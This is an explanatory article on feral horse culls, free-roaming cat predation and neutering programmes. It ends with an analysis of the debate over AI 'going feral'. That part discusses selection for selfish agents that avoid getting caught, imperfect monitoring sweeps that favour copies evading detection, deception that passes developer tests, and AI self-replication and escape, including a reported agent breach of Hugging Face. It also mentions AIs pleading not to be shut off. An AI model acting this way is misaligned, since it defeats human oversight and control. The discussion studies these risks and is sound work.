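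The state parliament repealed the heritage law in November 2025, by 19 votes to 7 in the upper house (Region (2025)). The old plan, including its target of 3,000 horses, stays in force until a new one replaces it, due by November 2027. Aerial shooting resumed in June 2026, and the federal opposition leader, Angus Taylor, who grew up in the area, joined a rally against it. Richard Swain argues in *Kosciuszko's oldest heritage deserves a voice* (2026) that the debate too often begins with the heritage of horses and leaves out Country, the Aboriginal term for ancestral land and everything that belongs to it.

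The two sides also disagree about how much the horses suffer. Campaigners say shooters have left horses with as many as 15 bullet wounds. The Invasive Species Council, which supports the cull, reports in *Third vet review confirms Kosciuszko horse control humane* (2026) that independent vets saw no horses with non-fatal wounds. It also reports that a court refused to stop the programme.

### How the law limits the methods

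Kosciuszko's heritage law protected a number of horses, while the park's plan determined how officials could remove the rest. Officials could therefore shoot thousands of horses that the state recognised as heritage. Fertility control was not a realistic alternative, because a specialist vet reported that no vaccine reliably lasts after a single dose, though the vet thought it might suit small, isolated groups.

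The American restrictions make removal much more expensive. An opponent of the Kosciuszko cull put the cost of aerial shooting at A$8.2 million (Monaro Post's *Emotions run high as Snowy Mountains Brumby cull continues*), which is about A$1,360 for each horse shot by the end of 2025. BLM spends more than that every year to keep each animal in holding.

Legal status can also depend on which agency manages the land. The 1971 Act does not cover national parks, so the National Park Service could plan to shoot the burros in the Grand Canyon. An animal welfare group airlifted more than 500 of them out around 1980 to prevent the shooting.

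Since 1978 the Act has required officials to destroy healthy excess animals that nobody will adopt, and since 2004 it has required them to sell some animals without conditions. But BLM's policy is not to sell to slaughterhouses, and in most years since the late 1980s Congress has used the annual budget to bar the agency from killing healthy animals. Congress could therefore allow the killing by leaving that condition out of a budget, without changing the Act.

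## How much harm do free-roaming cats do, and does neutering reduce their numbers?

Free-roaming cats have even more defenders than the horses of the American West, and as with the horses, people argue about whether fertility control can replace killing or removal. But neutered cats can still kill wildlife once they are returned outdoors. The evidence of harm is strongest on islands and in Australia. On other continents cats kill huge numbers of animals, but biologists have less often shown that this makes a species decline. Neutering can shrink a cat population if people neuter enough cats, over a wide enough area, for many years.

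### Owned, fed and feral cats

Free-roaming cats may be owned, fed by people or fully feral, and a cat can move between these groups, for example when its owner abandons it. *Spatial and Temporal Movements of Free-Roaming Cats and Wildlife* puts Australia's population at about 4.09 million owned cats and 2.8 million feral ones, which occupy more than 99.8% of the country.

Cats hunt and choose mates for themselves, and they also need little water, which helps them settle outdoors. They can live for months on the water in their food, according to *A global synthesis and assessment of free-ranging domestic cat diet* (Lepczyk, Fantle-Lepczyk and colleagues, 2023).

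Human food lets many more free-roaming cats live in one place. *Domestic cat management in the UK* explains that unowned cats are mostly solitary in the countryside, where they need large territories, but live at high densities around feeding stations. Feeding them does not reliably stop them from hunting.

### How the American estimate was built

The best-known estimate of how many animals cats kill comes from Loss, Will and Marra (2013), in *The impact of free-ranging domestic cats on wildlife of the United States*. They multiplied the number of cats in the contiguous United States by the share that hunt and the number of animals each hunting cat kills. They did this separately for owned and unowned cats, and counted farm cats, fed strays and feral cats as unowned. These are the figures for birds:

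| Input | Owned cats | Unowned cats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cats | About 84 million | 30–80 million |
| Share that go outdoors | 40–70% | All |
| Share of those that hunt | 50–80% | 80–100% |
| Birds per hunting cat per year | 4.2–18.3 brought home | 23.2–46.2 killed |
| Multiplier for prey not brought home | 1.2–3.3 | Not needed |
| Median estimate of birds killed per year | 684 million | 1.65 billion |

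If every input is at the middle of its range, pets kill 84 million × 0.55 × 0.65 × 11.25 × 2.25, or about 760 million birds. Unowned cats kill 55 million × 0.9 × 34.7, or about 1.7 billion. The researchers instead drew a random value for each input, multiplied the values, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median total was 2.4 billion birds a year, and 95% of the results fell between 1.3 and 4.0 billion. For mammals, the median was 12.3 billion and the corresponding range was 6.3 to 22.3 billion.

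The weakest input is the number of unowned cats, which nobody has counted. It accounted for 42% of the variation in the bird estimate and 51% in the mammal estimate. *An Examination of an Iconic Trap-Neuter-Return Program* cites population figures ranging from 32 million to nearly the number of owned cats.

The next weakest estimate is how many animals each unowned cat kills, which is based mostly on the contents of stomachs and droppings. Loss and colleagues assumed that if 10% of the samples contained bird remains, a cat ate one bird every ten days, or 36.5 a year. This may be too low, because a cat digests a meal within about 12 hours and one stomach can hold several birds.

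The figures for pets have problems too. *Uncontrolled Outdoor Access for Cats* describes a study in the south-eastern United States that put video cameras on pets. Only 44% of them hunted, below the range in the table. But they brought home only 23% of their prey, so they killed about 4.3 times as many animals as their owners saw, a multiple above the table's range, and the two errors partly cancel out.

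Alley Cat Allies, an American group that campaigns against killing cats, commissioned a statistical review of the estimate. *Responding to misinformation and criticisms regarding United States cat predation estimates* (Loss, Will and colleagues, 2018) reprints the review with the researchers' reply. The reviewer would have rejected the original paper, mainly because the researchers chose the ranges by judgement and applied small local studies to the whole country. One of those studies followed 12 cats near a nature reserve in Albany, New York, for three summer months, and another examined the stomachs of 86 cats killed in Oregon in the 1930s. The researchers reply that they used wide ranges because the evidence was uncertain, and that they adjusted for the time of year.

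The reviewer's objections are a good reason not to rely on the figure of 2.4 billion, but a weaker reason to think cats kill few birds. Even with every input at the bottom of its range, the estimate is about 640 million birds a year. The true figure could be lower only if at least one of the ranges is wrong.

### Kills and population decline

A large number of deaths does not prove that a species is declining. According to WellBeing International's *Revisiting the Cat Predation Issue*, the number of birds in North America fell from 10.1 billion in 1970 to 7.2 billion in 2018, but we should not assume that cats caused this. That 48-year loss is only slightly larger than the estimated number of birds cats kill in the United States each year, so new birds must replace nearly all of those killed.

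Whether cats reduce a bird population depends on how many of the birds they kill would have died anyway. Suppose 100 young birds leave the nest but there is winter food for only 40. If cats kill 30, 40 can still survive the winter, and ecologists call these deaths compensatory. If cats kill 70, only 30 are left. The 10 deaths beyond the first 60 are additive, because they lower the number that survive.

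Turner (2022), in *Outdoor domestic cats and wildlife*, argues that studies of cat kills rarely consider how many prey animals there are or how fast they breed. He estimates that cats kill 10 to 15% of American birds a year, which he thinks is normal for a predator. But the effect can still be serious in some places, and the national average combines common species with rare ones, which can less easily replace their losses.

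Local studies have had mixed results. Turner cites a three-year study of black redstarts, a songbird, in an area with many cats. Cats reduced the number of young by 12%, but the birds still produced more than enough to replace themselves. *Population impacts of free-ranging domestic cats on mainland vertebrates* (Loss and Marra, 2017) reports that cats in Washington, DC, caused 47% of the known deaths of gray catbird fledglings from predators. Cats probably turned that population into a "sink", which lasts only if birds keep arriving from elsewhere.

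The most direct evidence comes from an Australian experiment with native long-haired rats. Researchers enclosed some rats behind two-metre electric fences that kept predators out and others behind low fences that cats could cross. The rats behind the high fences survived throughout the study. Those behind the low fences died out within three months where cats visited often and within 16 months where cats visited less often. This shows that cats can wipe out a small population on a continent, but these rats were confined and no others could join them from outside.

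Cats also harm wildlife in ways other than hunting. When researchers placed a stuffed cat near blackbird nests in Britain, the parents brought less food to their chicks and other predators took more of the chicks. Cats spread disease too. One cat with feline leukaemia virus caused the deaths of five Florida panthers, a rare population of puma.

Loss and Marra think that officials should stop demanding proof of a decline before they act. This is sensible near a rare species, because by the time biologists can prove a decline, it may be too late to reverse. The argument is less persuasive for common city birds, where acting too late would do less harm.

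### Islands, continents and Australia

Lepczyk and colleagues combined 533 studies of cats' diets and found that cats eat 2,084 species, including about 9% of the world's birds. Of these species, 347 (17%) were near threatened, threatened or extinct. The proportion was 25% on islands and 9% on continents. Many island animals evolved without any cat-like predator, and a species that lives on only one island has no population elsewhere.

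Cats do not endanger every species they eat, and the list of those species includes the domestic cow, which they presumably scavenged. But 11 of the species on the list have since become extinct, at least in the wild, including the Stephens Island rockwren of New Zealand.

Cats have contributed to at least 63 vertebrate extinctions, or 26% of the modern extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, according to Loss and Marra. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* notes that the researchers who produced this count relied on their own reading of the literature and the international Red List of threatened species. Most of the evidence was observational, so the count is an informed judgement about causes that nobody could test. Cats were also rarely the only cause. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* found that rats, pigs, and the group that includes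 stoats and mongooses were also strongly associated with the loss of threatened species from islands.

Australia's wildlife has suffered much as island wildlife has. *Ranking buffel* attributes the extinction of 22 native mammals largely to cats and foxes. The effect of cats is hard to separate from that of foxes, except in the tropical north, where there are no foxes. Small marsupials have declined there too, and Loss and Marra cite a study that blames cats, which were helped by the loss of undergrowth where the marsupials could hide.

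In 2017 ecologists estimated that cats kill about 377 million birds a year in Australia. They attributed 61 million of these to pets and the rest to 2.8 million feral cats, or about 110 birds per feral cat. That is roughly three times the rate in the American estimate.

### How trap-neuter-return is meant to work

In trap-neuter-return (TNR), people catch free-roaming cats, sterilise them, usually mark an ear, and put them back where they caught them. The cats can no longer breed, so the colony should shrink as they die.

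Longer lives and more abandoned pets can offset most of the effect of neutering. The colony described earlier has 100 cats, with 30 surviving young, 40 deaths and 10 abandoned pets arriving each year. If neutering cuts the number of surviving young by 70%, to 9 per 100 cats, the colony settles at 10 ÷ (0.40 − 0.09), or 32 cats. But neutered cats tend to live longer, and if deaths fall to 30 per 100, the colony settles at 48. If the number of arrivals also doubles to 20 a year, it settles at 95, close to the original 100.

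In models, neutering therefore reduces cat numbers only at high coverage. *Cats Are Not Fish* cites one in which numbers fell only if people sterilised more than 75% of the fertile cats every year, while removing at least 50% of the cats achieved a similar reduction. Fertility vaccines for wild mares need similar coverage to sterilisation in cats. According to Best Friends Animal Society's *Even wildlife conservationists agree*, people in a later model had to sterilise at least 75% of the target population every six months to match even a modest programme of removal.

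### The experiment in Rishon LeZion

The best field test took place in Rishon LeZion, an Israeli city near Tel Aviv. Gunther, Hawlena and colleagues (2022), in *Reduction of free-roaming cat population requires high-intensity neutering in spatial contiguity*, followed its cats for 12 years. The city did no neutering from 2007 until late 2009. It then neutered cats intensively in about half of its neighbourhoods, and extended this to the whole city in late 2014. Vets sterilised 22,144 cats in all. Observers counted cats along fixed walking routes in 50 neighbourhoods each autumn from 2012 to 2014, and again in 2018:

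| Neighbourhoods | Measure | 2012 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with the least neutering in 2014 | Cats counted | 675 | 1,000 | 688 |
| | Share neutered | 22% | 19% | 69% |
| 15 with the most neutering in 2014 | Cats counted | 938 | 1,082 | 765 |
| | Share neutered | 66% | 80% | 77% |
| All 50 | Cats counted | 3,211 | 4,062 | 3,122 |
| | Share neutered | 47% | 51% | 72% |

While neutering covered only half the city, cat numbers did not fall, even in areas where 80% of the cats were neutered. Gunther and colleagues think unneutered cats moved in from nearby streets, although they did not track individual cats. After neutering was extended to the whole city, numbers fell by about 7% a year, which would halve the population in roughly ten years.

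The remaining fertile cats partly made up for the neutering. Observers counted 0.77 kittens for every unneutered female in 2014 and 1.74 in 2018. With fewer cats competing for food, the females may have had larger litters or lost fewer kittens. Reports of dead cats fell during the first years of neutering even as the number of living cats rose, which suggests that neutering also helped cats live longer.

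This is good evidence that neutering reduced the population, but the last stage had no untreated neighbourhoods for comparison. The researchers adjusted for human population and access to rubbish bins, and argue that other causes are unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall. But after nine years of neutering, which cost more than $1 million, the 2018 count was only 3% below that of 2012.

### Colonies that shrank and programmes that stalled

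Some smaller colonies have shrunk much faster. *Application of a Protocol Based on Trap-Neuter-Return (TNR)* reports that one on a Florida university campus fell from 155 cats to 23 in 11 years, a decline of about 16% a year. Another, in Newburyport, Massachusetts, went from about 300 cats to none in 17 years. The paper also states that TNR works better when people find homes for kittens and for tame adults, so neutering alone may not achieve such results.

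*The Role of Veterinarians in Managing Community Cats* cites a review of 66 programmes, which found that cat numbers fell by 54 to 100% where people combined neutering with some removal for at least nine years. Cats were removed through adoption or, if they were severely ill, euthanasia. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because failing programmes are less likely to last nine years.

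Other programmes have struggled with new arrivals. In Córdoba, Spain, 95% of the colonies reached high sterilisation rates, but growth in newly added colonies cancelled out reductions in the older ones, according to *Four Years of Promising Trap–Neuter–Return (TNR) in Córdoba, Spain*. In Rome, where many owners abandoned cats, organisers tried to teach people to be more responsible.

The number of operations is weak evidence that a neutering programme worked. *Implementing Nonlethal Solutions for Free-Roaming Cat Management in a County*, whose author co-founded one of the groups involved, reports that programmes in Hillsborough County, Florida, performed almost 128,000 targeted surgeries. Whether these reduced the population also depends on how many cats there were and how many arrived.

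### Removal, adoption and prevention

Removing a cat ends its hunting at once, while a cat that is neutered and returned can keep hunting. At the middle rate in the American estimate, an unowned cat kills about 170 birds in five years. Gunther and colleagues accept that TNR does not by itself prevent predation.

But killing cats does not keep numbers down if others replace them. *An Examination of an Iconic Trap-Neuter-Return Program* says no research suggests that the traditional American practice of taking stray cats to shelters and killing them reduces the number in a community. Removal might still work if enough cats were taken, because shelters mostly responded to complaints and probably removed far fewer than the 50% needed in the model.

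Adoption is the least controversial option because it removes the cat without killing it. It is limited by how many homes are available and how many cats are tame enough to live in them. A kitten can usually adjust to people, but an adult that grew up feral often cannot.

People can also reduce the food supply, for example by closing rubbish bins. Gunther and colleagues recommend combining this with neutering, so that there is less food for newcomers.

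Owners can also keep a cat indoors, which prevents all its hunting, or take measures to reduce the hunting of a cat that goes out. In trials that Turner cites, cats with a brightly coloured collar killed 19 times fewer birds than other cats in spring and 3.3 times fewer in autumn. Cats that ate grain-free food rich in meat protein brought home 36% less prey, and cats whose owners played with them for 5 to 10 minutes a day brought home 25% less. Results for bells are mixed.

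### What the different groups want

Best Friends and Alley Cat Allies oppose killing healthy cats and support trap-neuter-return (TNR). Best Friends accepts that TNR has to be intensive, and cites the finding about sterilising 75% of cats every six months as support for the method. Alley Cat Allies rejects the predation research and says there is nothing close to a scientific consensus behind it. In 2013 Wayne Pacelle, then president of the Humane Society of the United States, called it "virtually impossible" to determine how many cats live outside (Public Radio Tulsa's *Do We Really Know Cats Kill Billions*). He was right about that number, which is the weakest input to the predation estimates.

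Many conservation biologists want cats removed, at least from places with vulnerable wildlife. Loss and Marra think trap-neuter-return is largely ineffective and that feeding colonies helps them grow. The Israeli results, published later, partly support them, since few cities neuter more than 70% of their cats. Not all conservation biologists agree. Turner cites an article in *Conservation Biology* that calls the alarm over cats a "moral panic".

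Both sides can appeal to animal welfare. Sterilising and feeding a colony cat may improve its life, but the birds and mice it kills also suffer.

Public-health bodies are mainly concerned with rabies and toxoplasmosis. American authorities report rabies in cats more often than in any other domestic animal, and state public health veterinarians advise communities to remove strays. *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that spreads through cat faeces, can harm an unborn child, so health agencies advise pregnant women to avoid stray cats and cat litter. Turner notes that CALLISTO, an EU project on diseases that people catch from pets, warned against generalising that all outdoor cats are a serious danger.

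### Clearing cats from Marion Island

In 1949, staff at the weather station on Marion Island, a sub-Antarctic island of about 290 square kilometres that belongs to South Africa, brought in five cats to control mice. By the mid-1970s the island had more than 2,000 cats, which killed an estimated 450,000 petrels a year, or about 200 per cat.

In 1977 biologists released a feline virus, which cut the population from about 3,400 to about 600 in five years. The virus did not kill all the cats, so hunters shot the survivors at night and later used traps and poison. They removed the last cat in 1991, and the sea kept new cats from arriving.

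Seabirds usually benefit when people remove cats from an island, but *Cat Gets Its Tern* warns that rats sometimes multiply afterwards and eat eggs and chicks. On Marion Island, mice remained after the cats were removed, and they now attack albatrosses.

### Australia and New Zealand

In 2015 the Australian government set a target of killing two million feral cats by 2020. Ecologists objected that the number of dead cats does not show whether threatened animals are recovering, especially if people kill cats where few such animals live. A national plan adopted in 2024 focuses more on protecting particular species, including in fenced reserves and on islands without cats. Some places also restrict pet cats. In the Australian Capital Territory, for example, owners must confine any cat born since July 2022.

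New Zealand's Predator Free 2050 programme, which began in 2016, aims to eliminate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050. In November 2025 the government decided to add feral cats, but not pet cats, to the list.

Cats will be a harder target than rats or stoats in one respect, because lost and abandoned pets can replace the feral cats that hunters remove. When the government made its decision, no national law required owners to neuter or microchip their cats.

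## What do researchers mean when they say that AI could go feral?

An AI system is usually said to "go feral" when it copies itself without human supervision and people no longer decide which versions spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich took the term from animal breeding in *The Selfish Machine?* to answer a claim that natural selection will make AI dangerous. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher have since joined the debate, much of which depends on how well breeders ever controlled their animals.

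### Why competition might favour selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the original claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. AI systems meet all three, because many different systems exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and users adopt some more than others.

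Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) has more options if its rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" than if its rule is "don't break the law". A company that uses the looser rule will sometimes do better, and its rivals will copy it. Companies will also stop checking an agent's work after a year without mistakes, because checking costs money. Scrupulous developers cannot prevent this alone, since others can build agents that outcompete theirs.

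Even a small advantage would be enough to make one type of agent much more common. Suppose half of all agents follow the strict rule and half the loose one, and companies copy the loose ones 10% more often in each generation. After 24 generations, 91% of agents follow the loose rule. But if companies copied the strict ones 10% more often because customers preferred law-abiding agents, 91% would follow the strict rule. Lewontin's conditions imply that some type of agent will become more common, but not which type.

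### AI as a domestic animal

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and owners often kill an aggressive dog or prevent it from breeding.

Researchers who make this comparison judge whether AI is domesticated as they would for animals, by who controls its reproduction. Today's AI is domesticated by this test because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI chose to develop it, not because GPT-4 reproduced while competing with other models in the wild.

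Hendrycks had anticipated the objection. He thinks the line between artificial and natural selection is not useful here, because developers' choices depend on pressure from competitors as well as on what they would like AI to be. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become much safer, under strict regulation.

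Boudry and Friederich admit that, unlike aircraft and reactors, AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list every way it might fail, and that engineers do not fully understand how it works inside. They answer that breeders did not understand genetics either and still got the traits they wanted. But breeders also got traits they did not want. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, and farmed salmon became more vulnerable to predators although nobody selected for that. Breeding without understanding can therefore cause harm even if it does not make the animals selfish.

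They also stress that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could develop AI for its ability to kill, and that AI would still be domesticated, just as aggressive dog breeds such as the American Bully XL are. The test shows whether people control which systems spread, not whether their aims are good.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could pose "a grave danger to human societies" if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They think this could happen through human error or deliberately. For natural selection to occur, the copies would also have to vary. They add that a very intelligent AI might plan its own successors, in which case its evolution would not be blind. This limits what we can predict about AI from natural selection, but people would have lost control in either case.

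### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The second scenario is close to what Boudry and Friederich call going feral.

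Boudry describes two examples used by Müller and colleagues. Tierra is a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive, and some have evolved into parasites and parasites of those parasites, though only inside a closed system. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an AI system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such systems are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. He is right about the selection, but the system now produces the variation, which used to be the developer's job.

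Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. Developers instead select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive people and escape. AI need not match human intelligence to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

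They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and 100 of them have an inheritable feature that makes them harder to find. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. Between sweeps, the survivors copy themselves until there are a million again:

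| After sweep | Ordinary copies left | Evasive copies left | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9,950 | 2,488 | 20% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100,016 | 93% |

A weaker sweep that deleted half of the ordinary copies and a quarter of the evasive ones would take 29 rounds to reach the same share. Thorough but imperfect control therefore selects for evasion faster than weak control. But the example assumes that the copies can multiply about a hundredfold between sweeps. If they could only double between sweeps, three sweeps would delete nearly all the ordinary copies, but about 100 evasive ones would remain before each new sweep, because doubling replaces the half that a sweep deletes. As with island goats, people have to remove even the copies that are hardest to find faster than the rest can replace them.

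The researchers therefore want AI reproduction to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They also propose restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material.

### One breeder or many?

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, which published it in July 2026 with a reply. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks his opponents exaggerate how close it is.

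One dispute concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and alter them. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central programme. Breeders also took dogs in many different directions, so he expects that having many selectors makes a takeover by one selfish type of AI less likely. If somebody develops a model to commit crimes or keep users hooked, the harm comes from that person's aims and not from blind evolution.

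Boudry is right that selection by many people is still selection by people. That gives us reason to expect varied AI systems, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop a harmful one from spreading. A developer cannot recall the copies of a model it has published. American hunters who truck feral pigs to new counties also choose which pigs to move, and the pigs are still out of control.

### Intelligence, deception and computer viruses

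Boudry also doubts that selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Chess programs have become far better than any human player, and none has tried to escape. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are good evidence that skill alone does not produce such a drive. They are weaker evidence about whether AI could escape, because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers now select agents for their ability to write code and operate computers.

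The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that language models only appear to deceive. A moth's misleading wing patterns benefit it because moths that fool predators leave more young. A language model gains nothing comparable, because its spread does not depend on fooling anyone.

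That distinction matters for predicting how AI will evolve, but less for a developer choosing a safe model. If a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, the developer may release the wrong one, whatever caused the behaviour. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that deceive. But if their tests miss some kinds of deception, retraining could favour those kinds, which is the problem of imperfect control again. Boudry and Friederich had called a similar argument circular, because an AI would need to be selfish already to hide its selfishness. But as with the moth, selection would need only a difference in behaviour that happens to get past the tests.

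Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders judged dogs this way for millennia. But unlike a fault that a breeder overlooks in one puppy, a fault that a developer overlooks is present in every copy of the model.

The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws. Boudry does not discuss these experiments in his answer, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

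If an AI did go feral, Boudry thinks it would probably lead to a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and defenders have kept up with them. He also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

Neither comparison is as reassuring as it seems. Boudry and Friederich themselves consider most computer viruses poor examples of natural selection, because the viruses do not mutate. Their record is therefore weak evidence about AI that does evolve, although a few viruses rewrite their own code. Predators can also wipe out prey that did not evolve alongside them, as cats have helped to do on islands.

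### How much caution, and when?

Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulation now, because some experts think society could collapse. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm that giving up a technology can do. He says opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He accepts that a narrower principle for truly catastrophic risks might apply to AI, but doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether a system has goals of its own.

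Since both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, the practical question is how regulators would recognise a system that is becoming able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a later letter to PNAS, suggest assessing five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
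- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging models;
- what determines which versions survive, such as test scores, sales or evading detection;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside systems.

They would also require developers to record each version's ancestry, and would prohibit agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. This is more useful than choosing between "breeder" and "ecosystem", because control of reproduction comes in degrees. A system could have four of the properties and still need a person to start each copy, much as a pet cat may choose its own mate but depend on its owner for food. Ancestry records would help investigators trace an escaped model, though a thief or a hobbyist could stop keeping them.

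### "Feral technology" in a wider sense

Ravetz and colleagues wrote after an OpenAI agent had breached Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for building AI. They count a technology as feral even if it cannot reproduce by itself. Their main example is the printing press. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, but Martin Luther and other reformers used cheap pamphlets to spread ideas that led to political revolt. The English crown later brought the vernacular Bible under its control by commissioning the King James version. The telegraph similarly supported international finance, which brought larger cycles of speculation and collapse.

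In this sense, a technology can be feral even if people make every copy of it. The printing press had effects its early users did not intend, but people always had to operate it. This wider use of the word covers harms that Boudry and Friederich's test leaves out, including damage to markets or politics from AI that its owners fully control. But almost any technology with large unplanned effects would qualify, so this definition gives little guidance about when people could no longer switch a system off.

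Ravetz and colleagues also warn that attempts at control can make a feral system more dangerous, because a hurried fix might move bad behaviour to places where it is harder to see. They recommend small, reversible measures, outside critics and attention to weak signals. Hunters on Santa Cruz Island followed similar reasoning when they trapped pigs quietly before using helicopters, so that the survivors would not learn to hide. But when a measure is relaxed, a growing population can recover, as the pigs on Santiago did when rangers eased off their hunting.

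### Did breeding keep animals under control?

Müller and colleagues claim that animal breeding left human control intact. The claim fits some animals well, such as bulldogs and hens that do not sit on their eggs, which could not easily establish a feral population.

It does not fit cats, honey bees or pigs. Most cats choose their own mates, and beekeepers have little control over which drones a queen mates with. Farmers controlled pigs' reproduction with fences and constant attention, but the pigs could still breed on their own.

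These cases weaken the contrast that Müller and colleagues draw between animals and AI, but they do not make AI look safer. They also count against Boudry's reassurance, since a species can be domestic for thousands of years and still do well once it escapes human control.

Beekeeping in Brazil resembles the competition that Hendrycks describes. Beekeepers there lost interest in gentler bees that made less honey, and kept the fiercer, more productive ones away from people. In Puerto Rico, where residents probably destroyed the fiercest colonies, the bees became gentle. Beekeepers earn money from honey even when their neighbours get stung, so selection for docility may depend on whether the people at risk can remove dangerous animals, or dangerous AI systems.

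### Did control make animals harder to remove?

Some animal evidence suggests that imperfect control selects for escape. After Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill rabbits, the surviving rabbits evolved inherited resistance to it. Müller and colleagues describe this process.

But the animals hardest to remove had mostly learned to avoid hunters. Goats on Isabela hid when they heard helicopters, and pigs on Santiago stopped eating poisoned bait. Inherited wariness may also have become more common, but nobody seems to have tested for it, and campaigns lasting only a year or two leave little time for it to evolve. The antibiotic comparison therefore describes only part of what happened on these islands.

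For AI, the difference between learning and inheritance may matter much less. A kid does not inherit what its mother learned about helicopters, although it may learn by following her. Müller and colleagues point out that AI could pass on acquired traits directly. If one copy of an AI system found a way to avoid detection and saved it in its memory or code, every later copy could start with it. Systems might also copy traits from one another, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that such sharing weakens natural selection because it mixes lines of descent, but bacteria share genes freely and still evolve resistance.

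People have also made animals harder to remove. Fishermen in the Galápagos put goats back on islands that had been cleared of them, American hunters moved pigs, and campaigners won legal protection for wild horses. None of this required the animals to evolve. Hendrycks expects something similar with AI, because people may want to protect systems that are charming, that imitate a dead relative or that plead not to be turned off. Other people might keep a feral AI running because it makes them money. Antibiotic resistance is a poor model for this, because the people who help an AI survive would be acting for their own reasons, as the fishermen did.

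## Do feral animals resemble escaped AI systems more closely than wild invaders do?

Feral animals are a better model than wild invaders for where an escaped AI system would come from and how people might treat it, but a poor model for how fast it could multiply. AI agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, but in the terms used for animals they were free-roaming rather than feral, because there is no confirmed case of an AI system that kept copying itself outside a test without human help.

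### The case for the closer match

People built every AI system and every system it descends from. Boudry contrasts this with the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, whose lineage evolved under natural selection for hundreds of millions of years. A wild invader also arrives with traits that have already survived natural selection. An escaped AI system, like a farm pig, would arrive with the traits people selected and any others that came along with them.

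The resemblance is loose, though, because feral animals have wild ancestors. Australia's rabbits could draw on wild gene variants, whereas an AI system has none to recover. But language models learn from human writing, so they have another source of traits that nobody chose. Boudry accepts that they can mimic deceptive people.

Developers also know how they trained a model, whereas a wild invader such as the zebra mussel has no training to investigate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

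Developers train AI agents to browse websites, write code and use online services, so an escaped one would be suited to living off human institutions, much as feral cats and pigeons live around buildings. People may also release AI on purpose, as they have released pigs and goats. Users might defend an escaped system, as campaigners defend wild horses, but this is still a prediction.

### Aguirre's invasive species

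Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, prefers the comparison with wild invaders. In AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without constraints would be "an invasive species of intelligence". AGI means AI that can match human experts at a wide range of tasks without supervision. He compares it to the cane toad, the zebra mussel and the kudzu vine, which spread in places with plentiful resources and few defences against them. He thinks the digital world would offer AGI similar conditions, and that it could acquire resources, protect itself and multiply there.

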